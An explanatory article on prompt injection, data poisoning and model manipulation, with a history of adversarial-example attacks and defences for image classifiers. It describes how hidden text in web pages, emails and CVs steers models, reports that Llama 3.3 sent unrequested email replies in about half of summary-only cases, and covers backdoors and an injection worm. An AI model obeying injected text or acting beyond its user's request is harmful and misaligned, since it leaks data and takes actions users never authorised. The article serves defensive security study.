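# Prompt Injection, Data Poisoning and Model Manipulation: Security Risks of Language Models That Read Third-Party Data

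## How attackers reach a language model through other people's text

Firms build language models into email assistants, search engines, coding tools and customer-service desks. These models read incoming mail, web pages, shared files, open-source code and other text that neither the user nor the firm wrote. This third-party data is a security problem because whoever writes it can influence what the model does. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in the model's input that makes it act against the wishes of its user or the firm that deployed it. In data poisoning, the attacker plants material in the training data to change how the finished model behaves. In model manipulation, the attacker directly changes the model's weights, files or configuration.

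### How a language model handles text

Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next, based on the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again, building the answer one token at a time. The probabilities also depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while people use the model.

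In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in text from the internet. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing power. No developer can have people read that much text. The next stage, fine-tuning, uses far less material, of better quality. People write examples of good answers, other people compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer they preferred.

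Once the model is in a product, its input includes much more than the user's question. The deployer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions (such as "be a concise financial assistant") that software puts before everything else. Many products add retrieval, in which software responds to a question by searching a document store or the web and pasting the passages it finds into the input. Some also give the model tools. The model writes a request, such as a search or an email to send, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the input as text. A model that takes actions this way is called an agent.

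The model receives the deployer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label the parts, but the labels are also tokens in that sequence.

### The life of one document

Suppose a small pump manufacturer puts a maintenance guide on its website, and a crawler copies it into a training set. An attacker at this point needs control of the page when it is copied, but no access to the AI developer. The attacker could be the manufacturer or an intruder on its web server. Some training sets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. If the publisher of the list also supplies cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the original content, a downloader can detect the replacement, but not a page that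 was malicious from the start. Attackers can also target fine-tuning data, since developers sometimes gather it from large numbers of outside contributors.

An attack on training data reaches everyone who uses the model because it changes the model's weights. But it is slow and uncertain. The attacker cannot know whether the developer's filters will keep the poisoned page, and cannot revise it once training is over.

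Later, a firm that services pumps loads the same guide into the document store behind its in-house assistant. When a mechanic asks about a valve, the software pastes a passage from the guide into the model's input. Here the attacker must be able to write to something in the store, and the passage has to match a question that somebody will ask. The effect can begin the same day. It affects only people whose questions bring up the passage, and it ends for new questions when the firm deletes the document.

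Suppose a firm gives a model access to its mail and ordering system, and the model opens a manufacturer's live web page to check a part number. Whoever controls that page can try to send instructions to a program that can spend the firm's money. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that when a user had the Bing Chat sidebar open in Microsoft's browser, instructions on the current page steered the model even if the user could not see them. An attacker who uses a web page must wait for someone to visit it, but can push it up the search rankings. Email is more direct, because the attacker needs only an address to send text to the victim's assistant. Attackers can also trick users into pasting in the instructions, hide them in images, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

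An attacker who can alter the model's weights or files can also change its behaviour, whatever it reads. This requires write access to the model, a fine-tuning service that accepts the attacker's data, or a victim who downloads a model the attacker has prepared. The last route is realistic because most firms build on models that other organisations trained.

| Where the attacker acts | What the attacker needs | NIST's term for the access | Attack |
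|---|---|---|---|
| Text that a developer collects for training | Control of some pages, files or contributed answers before collection | Training data control | Data poisoning |
| Pages, files and mail that the model reads in use | The ability to write something the system will fetch or receive | Resource control | Indirect prompt injection |
| The user's own input | An account, or a public chat window | Query access | Direct prompt injection, jailbreaking |
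| Weights, model files, configuration | Write access, or a victim who installs the attacker's version | Model control (for the weights) | Model manipulation |

### Where the three classes begin and end

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Poisoning can lower a model's quality overall, cause wrong behaviour on a few chosen topics, or create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A backdoor is an outcome rather than a separate route of attack, since attackers can create one either by poisoning data or by altering a model directly.

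Prompt injection, in the same taxonomy, exploits the practice of joining untrusted input to a prompt that a more trusted party wrote. It is direct when the attacker is the system's main user and indirect when the text arrives through a resource the attacker controls. Vassilev and colleagues classify "knowledge base poisoning" as indirect prompt injection, although the name suggests data poisoning. This makes sense because poisoning a document store does not change the model's weights, and the remedy is to clean the store, whereas a model that has learned from poisoned data keeps what it learned after the source page is gone.

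NIST uses "model poisoning" for attacks on the model itself that work through control of its weights. "Model manipulation" is a little broader and also covers files and configuration. Other bodies use the phrase more loosely. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* lists model manipulation next to data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, without defining it. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance issued in May 2026 by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, lists it among ways to compromise an agent, alongside credential theft and message tampering, also without a definition. A deployer who has to "protect against model manipulation" cannot tell from such lists whether checking the model's files is enough, or whether a misleading email also counts as manipulation.

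Attacks in different classes can share the same goal. Vassilev and colleagues name four goals: making a system unavailable, making its output serve the attacker, extracting private information, and enabling misuse that the system's owner has tried to block. Indirect prompt injection alone can serve the first three. Greshake and colleagues describe injected text that stops a model from giving useful answers, makes it summarise a document wrongly, or makes it send personal data to the attacker. They also describe a worm, in which an email assistant reads a malicious message and sends copies of it to other people. They observed that an attacker sometimes only had to state a goal, and the model produced the persuasive text or follow-up searches without further instructions.

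### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which the attacker is a user trying to get a model to produce something its developer has trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the victim is usually the user or the deployer, and the attacker may never interact with the system.

The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, objected to confusing it with jailbreaking in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison (2024)). He counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. As maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes the post, "if there's no concatenation of trusted and untrusted strings, it's not prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security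 Meetup*, blamed the confusion on the name, because people who have never heard of SQL injection, an older attack on databases, guess that prompt injection means typing a bad prompt into a chatbot.

The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters in practice because defences against jailbreaks look for harmful content, and a successful prompt injection may contain none. Forwarding an email, for example, is an ordinary task for an assistant, and it becomes an attack only because of who receives the email. The two categories also overlap. An attacker can place a jailbreak inside a web page to help the injected instructions override the system prompt. A user who talks a company's chatbot into revealing its system prompt is performing a direct prompt injection against the company that deployed it.

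### Where the terms come from

The AI security firm Preamble made the earliest documented report of prompt injection. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) states that the firm wrote privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, after finding that injected text could disrupt classification tasks on GPT-3, and that OpenAI acknowledged the message within half an hour. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), an article for the security company NCC Group, also dates the first report to May 2022 and credits it to Jon Cefalu.

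The public learned of the problem in September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples online. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a passage that contained an instruction, and the model followed the instruction instead of translating it. It did so even with a warning that the passage might contain tricks. The next day, 12 September, Willison (2022) named the attack "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Within the week, people were using the same attack on a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot, and one of them got it to threaten the president. Preamble published its correspondence on 22 September. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* claims the discovery but credits Willison with the name, and Willison says he did not discover the attack.

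In most of these early cases, the attacker typed directly into the application. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which the attacker leaves text where the application may retrieve it. They tested such attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built around GPT-4. Attackers could now use prompt injection to attack other people, not just to make a chatbot produce embarrassing output. Companies were connecting models to search engines and mailboxes at the time.

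### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. A badly written website inserts whatever a visitor types into the username box directly into a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can rewrite the command, and perhaps delete a table. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the username separately, so that the database treats the username as a value whatever it contains. In 2022 Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader soon pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had such slots, and that text in the data slot could still take over the model. By April 2023 Willison considered the idea extremely difficult to build on the models of the time, if it was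 possible at all.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the fullest case for that pessimism on 8 December 2025, in David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It addresses security professionals who assume they already know this kind of bug. In its example, a recruiter's system tells a model to score a CV against the job's requirements, then adds the candidate's CV. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the application. The system supplied the CV as data, but the model may follow the hidden text as an instruction.

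Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but a database engine distinguishes the commands it executes from the values it stores or compares, and a parameterised query enforces that distinction. According to David C, a language model has no such distinction, only the "next token". Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions from the right source, mark which passages are data, or scan for attacks, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

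David C instead compares a language model to a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check whose request it is serving. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because the confusion comes from how it processes text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe the damage an attacker can do through a powerful deputy. In their scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent to approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent made every request.

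NIST does not treat the comparison with SQL injection as dangerous. Vassilev and colleagues call the two flaws similar because both come from mixing data with instructions, and *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), presents agent hijacking as the latest form of a very old problem. NIST and the NCSC still agree on the cause, and NIST also advises designers to assume that injections can succeed. The NCSC adds a warning that an engineer who hears "SQL injection" will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, and may buy a product that claims to be one.

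The NCSC's argument that a model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data does not prove that training could never teach it a very reliable one. But without a built-in boundary, the evidence that a model reliably separates the two has to come from testing, and a test can show only that certain attacks failed. Willison considers even a defence that works 99% of the time a failure in application security, because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

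Deployers still face residual risk, the risk that remains after every control is in place. David C recommends relying mainly on ordinary, non-AI safeguards that limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds, and secondarily on measures that make injection harder. David C also advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. In 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, including the NCSC, went further and told organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

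## Image classifiers: adversarial examples and the defences built for them

Before firms put language models into products, much of the research on attacking machine learning concerned classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories. An image classifier takes a picture as a list of pixel values and returns a label, such as "panda", with a confidence score. Prompt injection does not apply to it because it follows no instructions. Attackers instead alter the picture, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the classifier mislabels it. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They have been building defences against such pictures for more than ten years, but other researchers have broken most of the defences that were tested closely.

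### The first attacks

Two groups described the problem in 2013. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 conference paper that went online four years later, describes attacks on detectors that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords in a file's internal structure. An attacker cannot easily remove parts of a PDF without breaking it, but can add harmless ones, so Biggio and colleagues allowed only additions and capped their number. They computed which additions would lower the detector's score fastest. The simplest detectors, which add up weighted keyword counts, missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker with only 100 sample files and the detector's labels for them did nearly as well as one who knew the detector completely.

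Neural networks at first looked much safer. Biggio and colleagues found that this was because the score was almost flat around most malicious files, so the attack had no slope to follow. When they added a term that drew each file towards known harmless ones, the attack became far more effective. The networks had been hard to search but not secure, and many later defences looked secure for the same reason.

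Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could fool image classifiers without visibly changing the picture. One of their targets was AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average change across 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

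Random noise does much less harm than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many adversarial examples also worked on networks other than the one they were made for, including networks trained on different pictures. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks. An attacker can therefore sometimes build a substitute network and develop adversarial examples on it without access to the target.

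*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known picture in the field, which the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces. GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of 0.007 to each pixel value, it labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's internal scale, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step a pixel value can take in an 8-bit image.

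### The attacker's problem and the perturbation budget

Researchers usually write the attack as an optimisation problem:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, written as a list of numbers, and y is its correct label. θ (theta) stands for the classifier's weights. L is the loss, a number that is low when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability and high when it does not. The attacker cannot change x, y or θ, and chooses only δ (delta), the list of changes added to the pixel values. ‖δ‖ is the size of that change, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the defence assumes an attacker can make.

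The correct label y stays fixed throughout, which makes sense only because ε is small. A picture of a panda still shows a panda when every pixel is one step brighter or darker. With no limit, the attacker could substitute a photograph of a gibbon, and "gibbon" would be the right answer. A robustness figure therefore means little without its budget, and a badly chosen budget can make it meaningless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, criticised an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. An attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier can recover the label from a grey image.

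One measure of the size of δ is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. Under this norm, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight brightness steps. Another measure is the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line length of δ. A large change to a few values can have the same ℓ2 norm as a small change to many. For example, an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 lets the attacker change one value by 255 steps or each of 1,000 values by 8.

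Attackers find a good δ using the gradient, which gives how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel value increases. Developers use the same calculation in training to adjust the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the total change back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. Both methods need access to the weights, which researchers call white-box access. Without it, attackers can query the classifier repeatedly or build a substitute model.

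Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such small changes can have such a large effect. Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every value by ε in the harmful direction changes the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the total changes by about 10.5, although no single value changes by more than 0.007. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks behave enough like this sum for the same attack to work, and their results support that.

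### Adversarial training

The most durable defence trains the network on attacks. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem from above, and the average runs over the training pictures and their labels. The outer part is the developer's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even under the worst attack within the budget. In practice, the training software uses PGD against the current network to alter each picture in a batch, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered pictures correctly. It repeats the attack for each new batch because the old adversarial examples may no longer fool the updated network.

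The attack used in training has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on examples from their one-step method, which cut its error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that, with larger budgets, networks trained this way learned to handle the one-step examples but had no resistance to PGD. They therefore trained with seven PGD steps, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The resulting network correctly classified 45.8% of pictures under a 20-step attack and 87.3% of unaltered pictures, compared with 95.2% of unaltered pictures for the same kind of network after ordinary training. The method also needed large networks, and some small ones gave every picture the same label.

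If software could solve the inner problem exactly, a low loss would prove that no attack within the budget works. PGD finds a good attack, but a better one may exist. To see how likely that was, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the final losses were all very similar. This is fair evidence, though not proof, that other gradient attacks will not do much better. The evidence covers only attacks within the budget. Their digit classifier, trained with a budget of 0.3, lost accuracy sharply soon after attacks exceeded 0.3.

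### Filtering and transforming the input

Another idea is to clean the picture before the classifier receives it. An adversarial change depends on a precise pattern of tiny adjustments, so disturbing the pattern might remove the attack and leave the panda recognisable. A firm could add such a filter to an existing classifier without the expense of retraining it.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined five such transformations by Guo and colleagues. Three were standard: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, and JPEG compression. The fourth dropped random pixels and filled them in smoothly, and the fifth rebuilt the picture from small patches of clean images. The strongest kept ImageNet accuracy above 60% in Guo and colleagues' own tests.

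Those tests failed to find attacks because the transformations interfere with the gradient. JPEG compression rounds numbers off, so a tiny change to a pixel often changes nothing in the output, and the gradient is useless. Because a compressed picture looks almost the same as the original, Athalye and colleagues could treat the transformation as if it did nothing when computing the gradient, while still applying it when computing the classifier's answer. For transformations with a random element, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. These attacks reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered, and the attackers could choose which wrong label the classifier gave.

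A later defence, ME-Net, also discarded random pixels and reconstructed the picture. Its designers knew about these attacks and tested against one of them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reproduced that test in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and got the same 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the version without adversarial training. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random draws at each step, which the designers had not done, accuracy fell to 15%.

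### Attacks by people who knew the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Athalye and colleagues made adaptive attacks on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to have white-box robustness, but without proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients: the gradient was missing, random or numerically useless, so standard attacks failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. The adaptive attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. One defence's designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but a modified version of it reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claimed accuracy of the other two defences, which were both forms of adversarial training.

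One response was to require better testing. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented them all. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to suit their own.

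| Defence | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the later attack | Who attacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations (ImageNet) | Over 60% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend, which moves a picture towards more typical ones (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding of pixel values, with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
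| k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | About 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Adversarial training alone (CIFAR-10) | 45.8% | 47% | Athalye and colleagues |

Combining adversarial training with thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All or ME-Net produced a less robust network than adversarial training alone. The added defence probably also hampered the attack used during training, so the network was trained on weaker adversarial examples. Adding a second defence can therefore reduce security even as measured robustness rises.

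Defences that try to detect adversarial examples did no better. One detector compared the classifier's output on a picture with its output on noisy copies, because its designers expected adversarial examples to be unusually sensitive to noise. They reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial examples whose internal scores matched those of ordinary pictures, and the detector caught none of them.

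Some defences kept part of their robustness after being circumvented. An ensemble of adversarially trained detectors fell from 55% to 37% in one configuration and from 30% to 11% in another, and Tramèr and colleagues thought further large reductions unlikely. They had picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for all published defences. It does show that peer review and a sincere adaptive test by the designers were poor evidence of robustness, even in a field where everyone could inspect the code. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

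### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

A mathematical proof can rule out attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave such a proof for a method that, unlike earlier certified defences, works with networks of any size.

The method starts from an ordinary classifier f, preferably one trained on noisy pictures. To label a picture x, software makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer. This voting procedure is a new, smoothed classifier, g. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma). Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label A, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the label A to every picture that lies less than a distance R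 from x, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

and distance means the ℓ2 norm. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about −1.28 for 0.1.

Suppose that σ = 0.5, that 90% of noisy copies get the label "panda" and that the other 10% get "gibbon". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

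The proof finds the worst case. When an attacker shifts the picture by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote can change only gradually. Among classifiers that give "panda" 90% of the original vote, the panda share falls fastest for one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For that classifier, the share after a shift of length d is Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ converts positions on the curve back into probabilities. With σ = 0.5, the share reaches one half when d = 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. Any other classifier with the same original votes needs a shift at least that long to reach one half. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

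The certificate for a picture x therefore means that g(x + δ) = A for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R. This holds even if the attacker knows the weights and the defence. But A may be the wrong label, in which case the smoothed classifier g is wrong for all of these changes. The certificate applies only to g, so it does not protect a firm that runs f without the voting. It also does not cover changes of length R or more, and rotating a picture slightly can easily produce one.

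Software cannot compute p_A exactly, so it estimates a cautious lower bound from a sample of noisy copies and takes p_B to be 1 minus that bound. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. If the classifier labelled 90,000 of those copies "panda" in the example above, the lower bound would be about 0.897 and the certified radius about 0.63. When no label has a clear enough majority, the software returns no label, and an attacker can sometimes force this with a change just inside the certified radius.

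On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. The classifier that was best at 0.5 got 67% of these right, and the one that was best at 3.0 got 44%. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds on their hardware, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction without a certificate.

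These radii are small. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture, moves each value by less than half a brightness step. An attacker with the common ImageNet budget of 4/255 per value can produce a change of length 6.1. The certified figures and the ordinary test figures for ImageNet are therefore not directly comparable, because they apply to very different attackers.

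### Image robustness in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 of its models, published up to 2024. On CIFAR-10, with the same budget of 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used, the most robust model classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% under attack, up from 45.8% in 2017. The best model still failed on about a quarter of pictures under attack, in a task with only ten categories and a budget fixed in advance. The 98 models tested at this setting averaged 53.44% under attack.

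Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison reached 99.5%. Part of its lead over the defended models comes from differences in design, so Bunzel also compared each defended model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points. On ImageNet, at half the budget, the average loss was 8.5 points, and the 30 defended models averaged 73.1% on unaltered pictures and 46.7% under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026) includes a new test of RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, in which one defended network scored 75.0% on unaltered pictures and 53.6% under AutoAttack.

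The leaderboard figures are best read as upper limits on robustness, because they come from AutoAttack, an automatic tool. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no such tool can replace an attack designed by hand for a particular defence. AutoAttack's creators had tested it on four of the same thirteen defences. On two of those four, it only partly succeeded, while Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence completely.

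*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026) reviews the same history and concludes that adversarial training still holds up in tests, but scales poorly to larger models and protects poorly against kinds of change not included in the training. For multimodal systems, which take in pictures as well as text, the paper finds no defence that satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

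## Why those defences carry over poorly to language models

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing have held up best among the image defences. Both assume a perturbation budget, which limits how much an attacker can change an image, and a correct label that stays the same for every change within that limit. Someone who writes an email for a language model to read has no such limit, and the right response to the email may depend on facts that the email does not contain.

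### The two settings compared

| Assumption | Image classifier | Language model that reads third-party data |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | At most ε, fixed in advance | As much text as the attacker can get into the input |
| Form of the input | Pixel values, which can move in tiny steps | Tokens, which an attacker can only add, remove or swap |
| Right answer | One label, which small changes do not affect | Many acceptable answers, and actions that are right or wrong depending on who asked |
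| Who attacks whom | Whoever supplies the picture attacks the classifier's operator | Whoever wrote the text attacks the user or the deployer |
| Harm | A wrong label | False answers, leaked data or unwanted actions, which can look like ordinary work |
| Time of attack | In use, after training has ended | In use, or during any of several stages of training |

Image researchers limited attackers to small changes because it was surprising that a picture could look normal to people and still fool a classifier. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) points out that people do not usually check what goes into a language model, so invisible changes are of little use to an attacker. Someone who plants text in a web page may want to hide it from visitors, but the only firm limit on the length of hidden text is how much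 the model can read at once. The paper suggests limiting the attacker's computing power instead of the size of the change. That makes sense for attacks that software has to search for, but a person can write a prompt injection by hand with almost no computing.

The budget was a simplification even for images. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call resistance to small changes necessary for security but not sufficient. The budget did let researchers compare defences under the same rules, and they have no agreed equivalent for text.

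Text is also harder to search than images. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and follow the gradient, but there is no token halfway between "send" and "delete". The best-known automatic method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens and then tries large numbers of them. Jain and colleagues estimated that it takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than image attacks. This slows attackers down, but it also means adversarial training needs far more computation, and it makes tests less reliable because an automatic attack may fail only because its search was poor. Rando and colleagues found that people were still better than optimisers at finding the worst inputs.

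A deployer who adds image input to a language model takes on the older weaknesses of image classifiers in addition to those of text. Pixel inputs are continuous, and according to Jain and colleagues, they gave attackers their first way to run gradient-based attacks on language models.

Harm is also harder to measure. Researchers can count a classifier's wrong labels, but "harmful" text has no formal definition, so they often ask another language model to judge it, and that model can make mistakes or be attacked itself. Prompt injection is easier to score, since a tester can check, for example, whether the model sent the email the attacker asked for, but it is difficult to build a realistic test environment with working tools. For data poisoning, a clean experiment would train the same model with and without the poison, but Rando and colleagues note that one training run of a large model can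 cost millions of dollars.

### The same words from two people

Suppose a user types "Send the file to Anna" into an assistant that can read and send mail. The assistant should send the file. The next day the user asks for a summary of new mail, and a stranger's message contains the same sentence, but this time the assistant should not send the file. A filter that receives only the sentence gives the same result on both days, so it is wrong on one of them. More training examples would not help, because the input does not show whether the user or the stranger wrote the sentence.

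When the user and a stranger write the same sentence, the correct label can differ even though the change, as image defences measure it, has size zero. No value of ε therefore gives a region in which the correct label is constant, so the kind of certificate used for images cannot apply. Randomised smoothing would take a vote over many variations of the sentence and give the same answer for both writers, perhaps by a large majority.

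Pant and Lohani (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, make a more general version of this argument. They consider a system that has to work out, from the model's internal representation of a text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted texts are equally common, the lowest error rate that any method can reach is

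(1 − D)/2

where D is the total variation distance between the two groups, a measure of how little they overlap. With no overlap, D is 1 and a perfect method could exist. With identical groups, D is 0 and nothing beats guessing. Ordinary emails differ a good deal from ordinary user requests, so the error could be small in everyday use. But an attacker chooses the words and can imitate a user. Pant and Lohani conclude that perfect prevention is impossible unless the system enforces a separation between trusted and untrusted text.

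Products already use labels to tell the model where each passage came from, but the model may give them little weight. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a text, and found that the representation followed the text's style more than its label. When a command on a web page sounded like a user, the model represented it much like a real user's command. Separate detectors have a related weakness. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), false alarms on harmless text correlated somewhat more with instruction-like wording (0.28) than with the source of the text (0.22), though both correlations were modest.

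Some researchers want to build a record of each token's source into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) represents a token with different numbers depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) carries labels of origin through every stage of the model's calculation. Both designs supply the information that the filter in the example lacked.

Knowing the source of an instruction does not settle what the assistant should do. A user may say "do whatever Ben asks in his last email", which gives Ben's instructions authority they would not otherwise have. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) points out that when a system's policy trusts a source, it does not authorise every instruction in that source. For example, a colleague's email can ask for something well outside the user's task.

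Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested this with 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had authority to act or said something neutral, such as that an automatic reply would be fine. Whether the assistant should send a reply depended on whether the user had asked for one or had asked only for a summary. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, were given only the emails, without the user's request, and had to pick out those that claimed authority. They scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The emails contained none of the stock phrases that such detectors learn to recognise, so the result shows a gap in their coverage but does not measure how well they detect cruder attacks.

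The language model Llama 3.3 70B did receive the user's request, but it often went beyond it, even when the email made no false claim. When the user had asked for a reply, the model sent one in more than 97% of cases. When the user had asked only for a summary, it still sent a reply in 54.0% of cases with the claim of authority and 49.8% without it.

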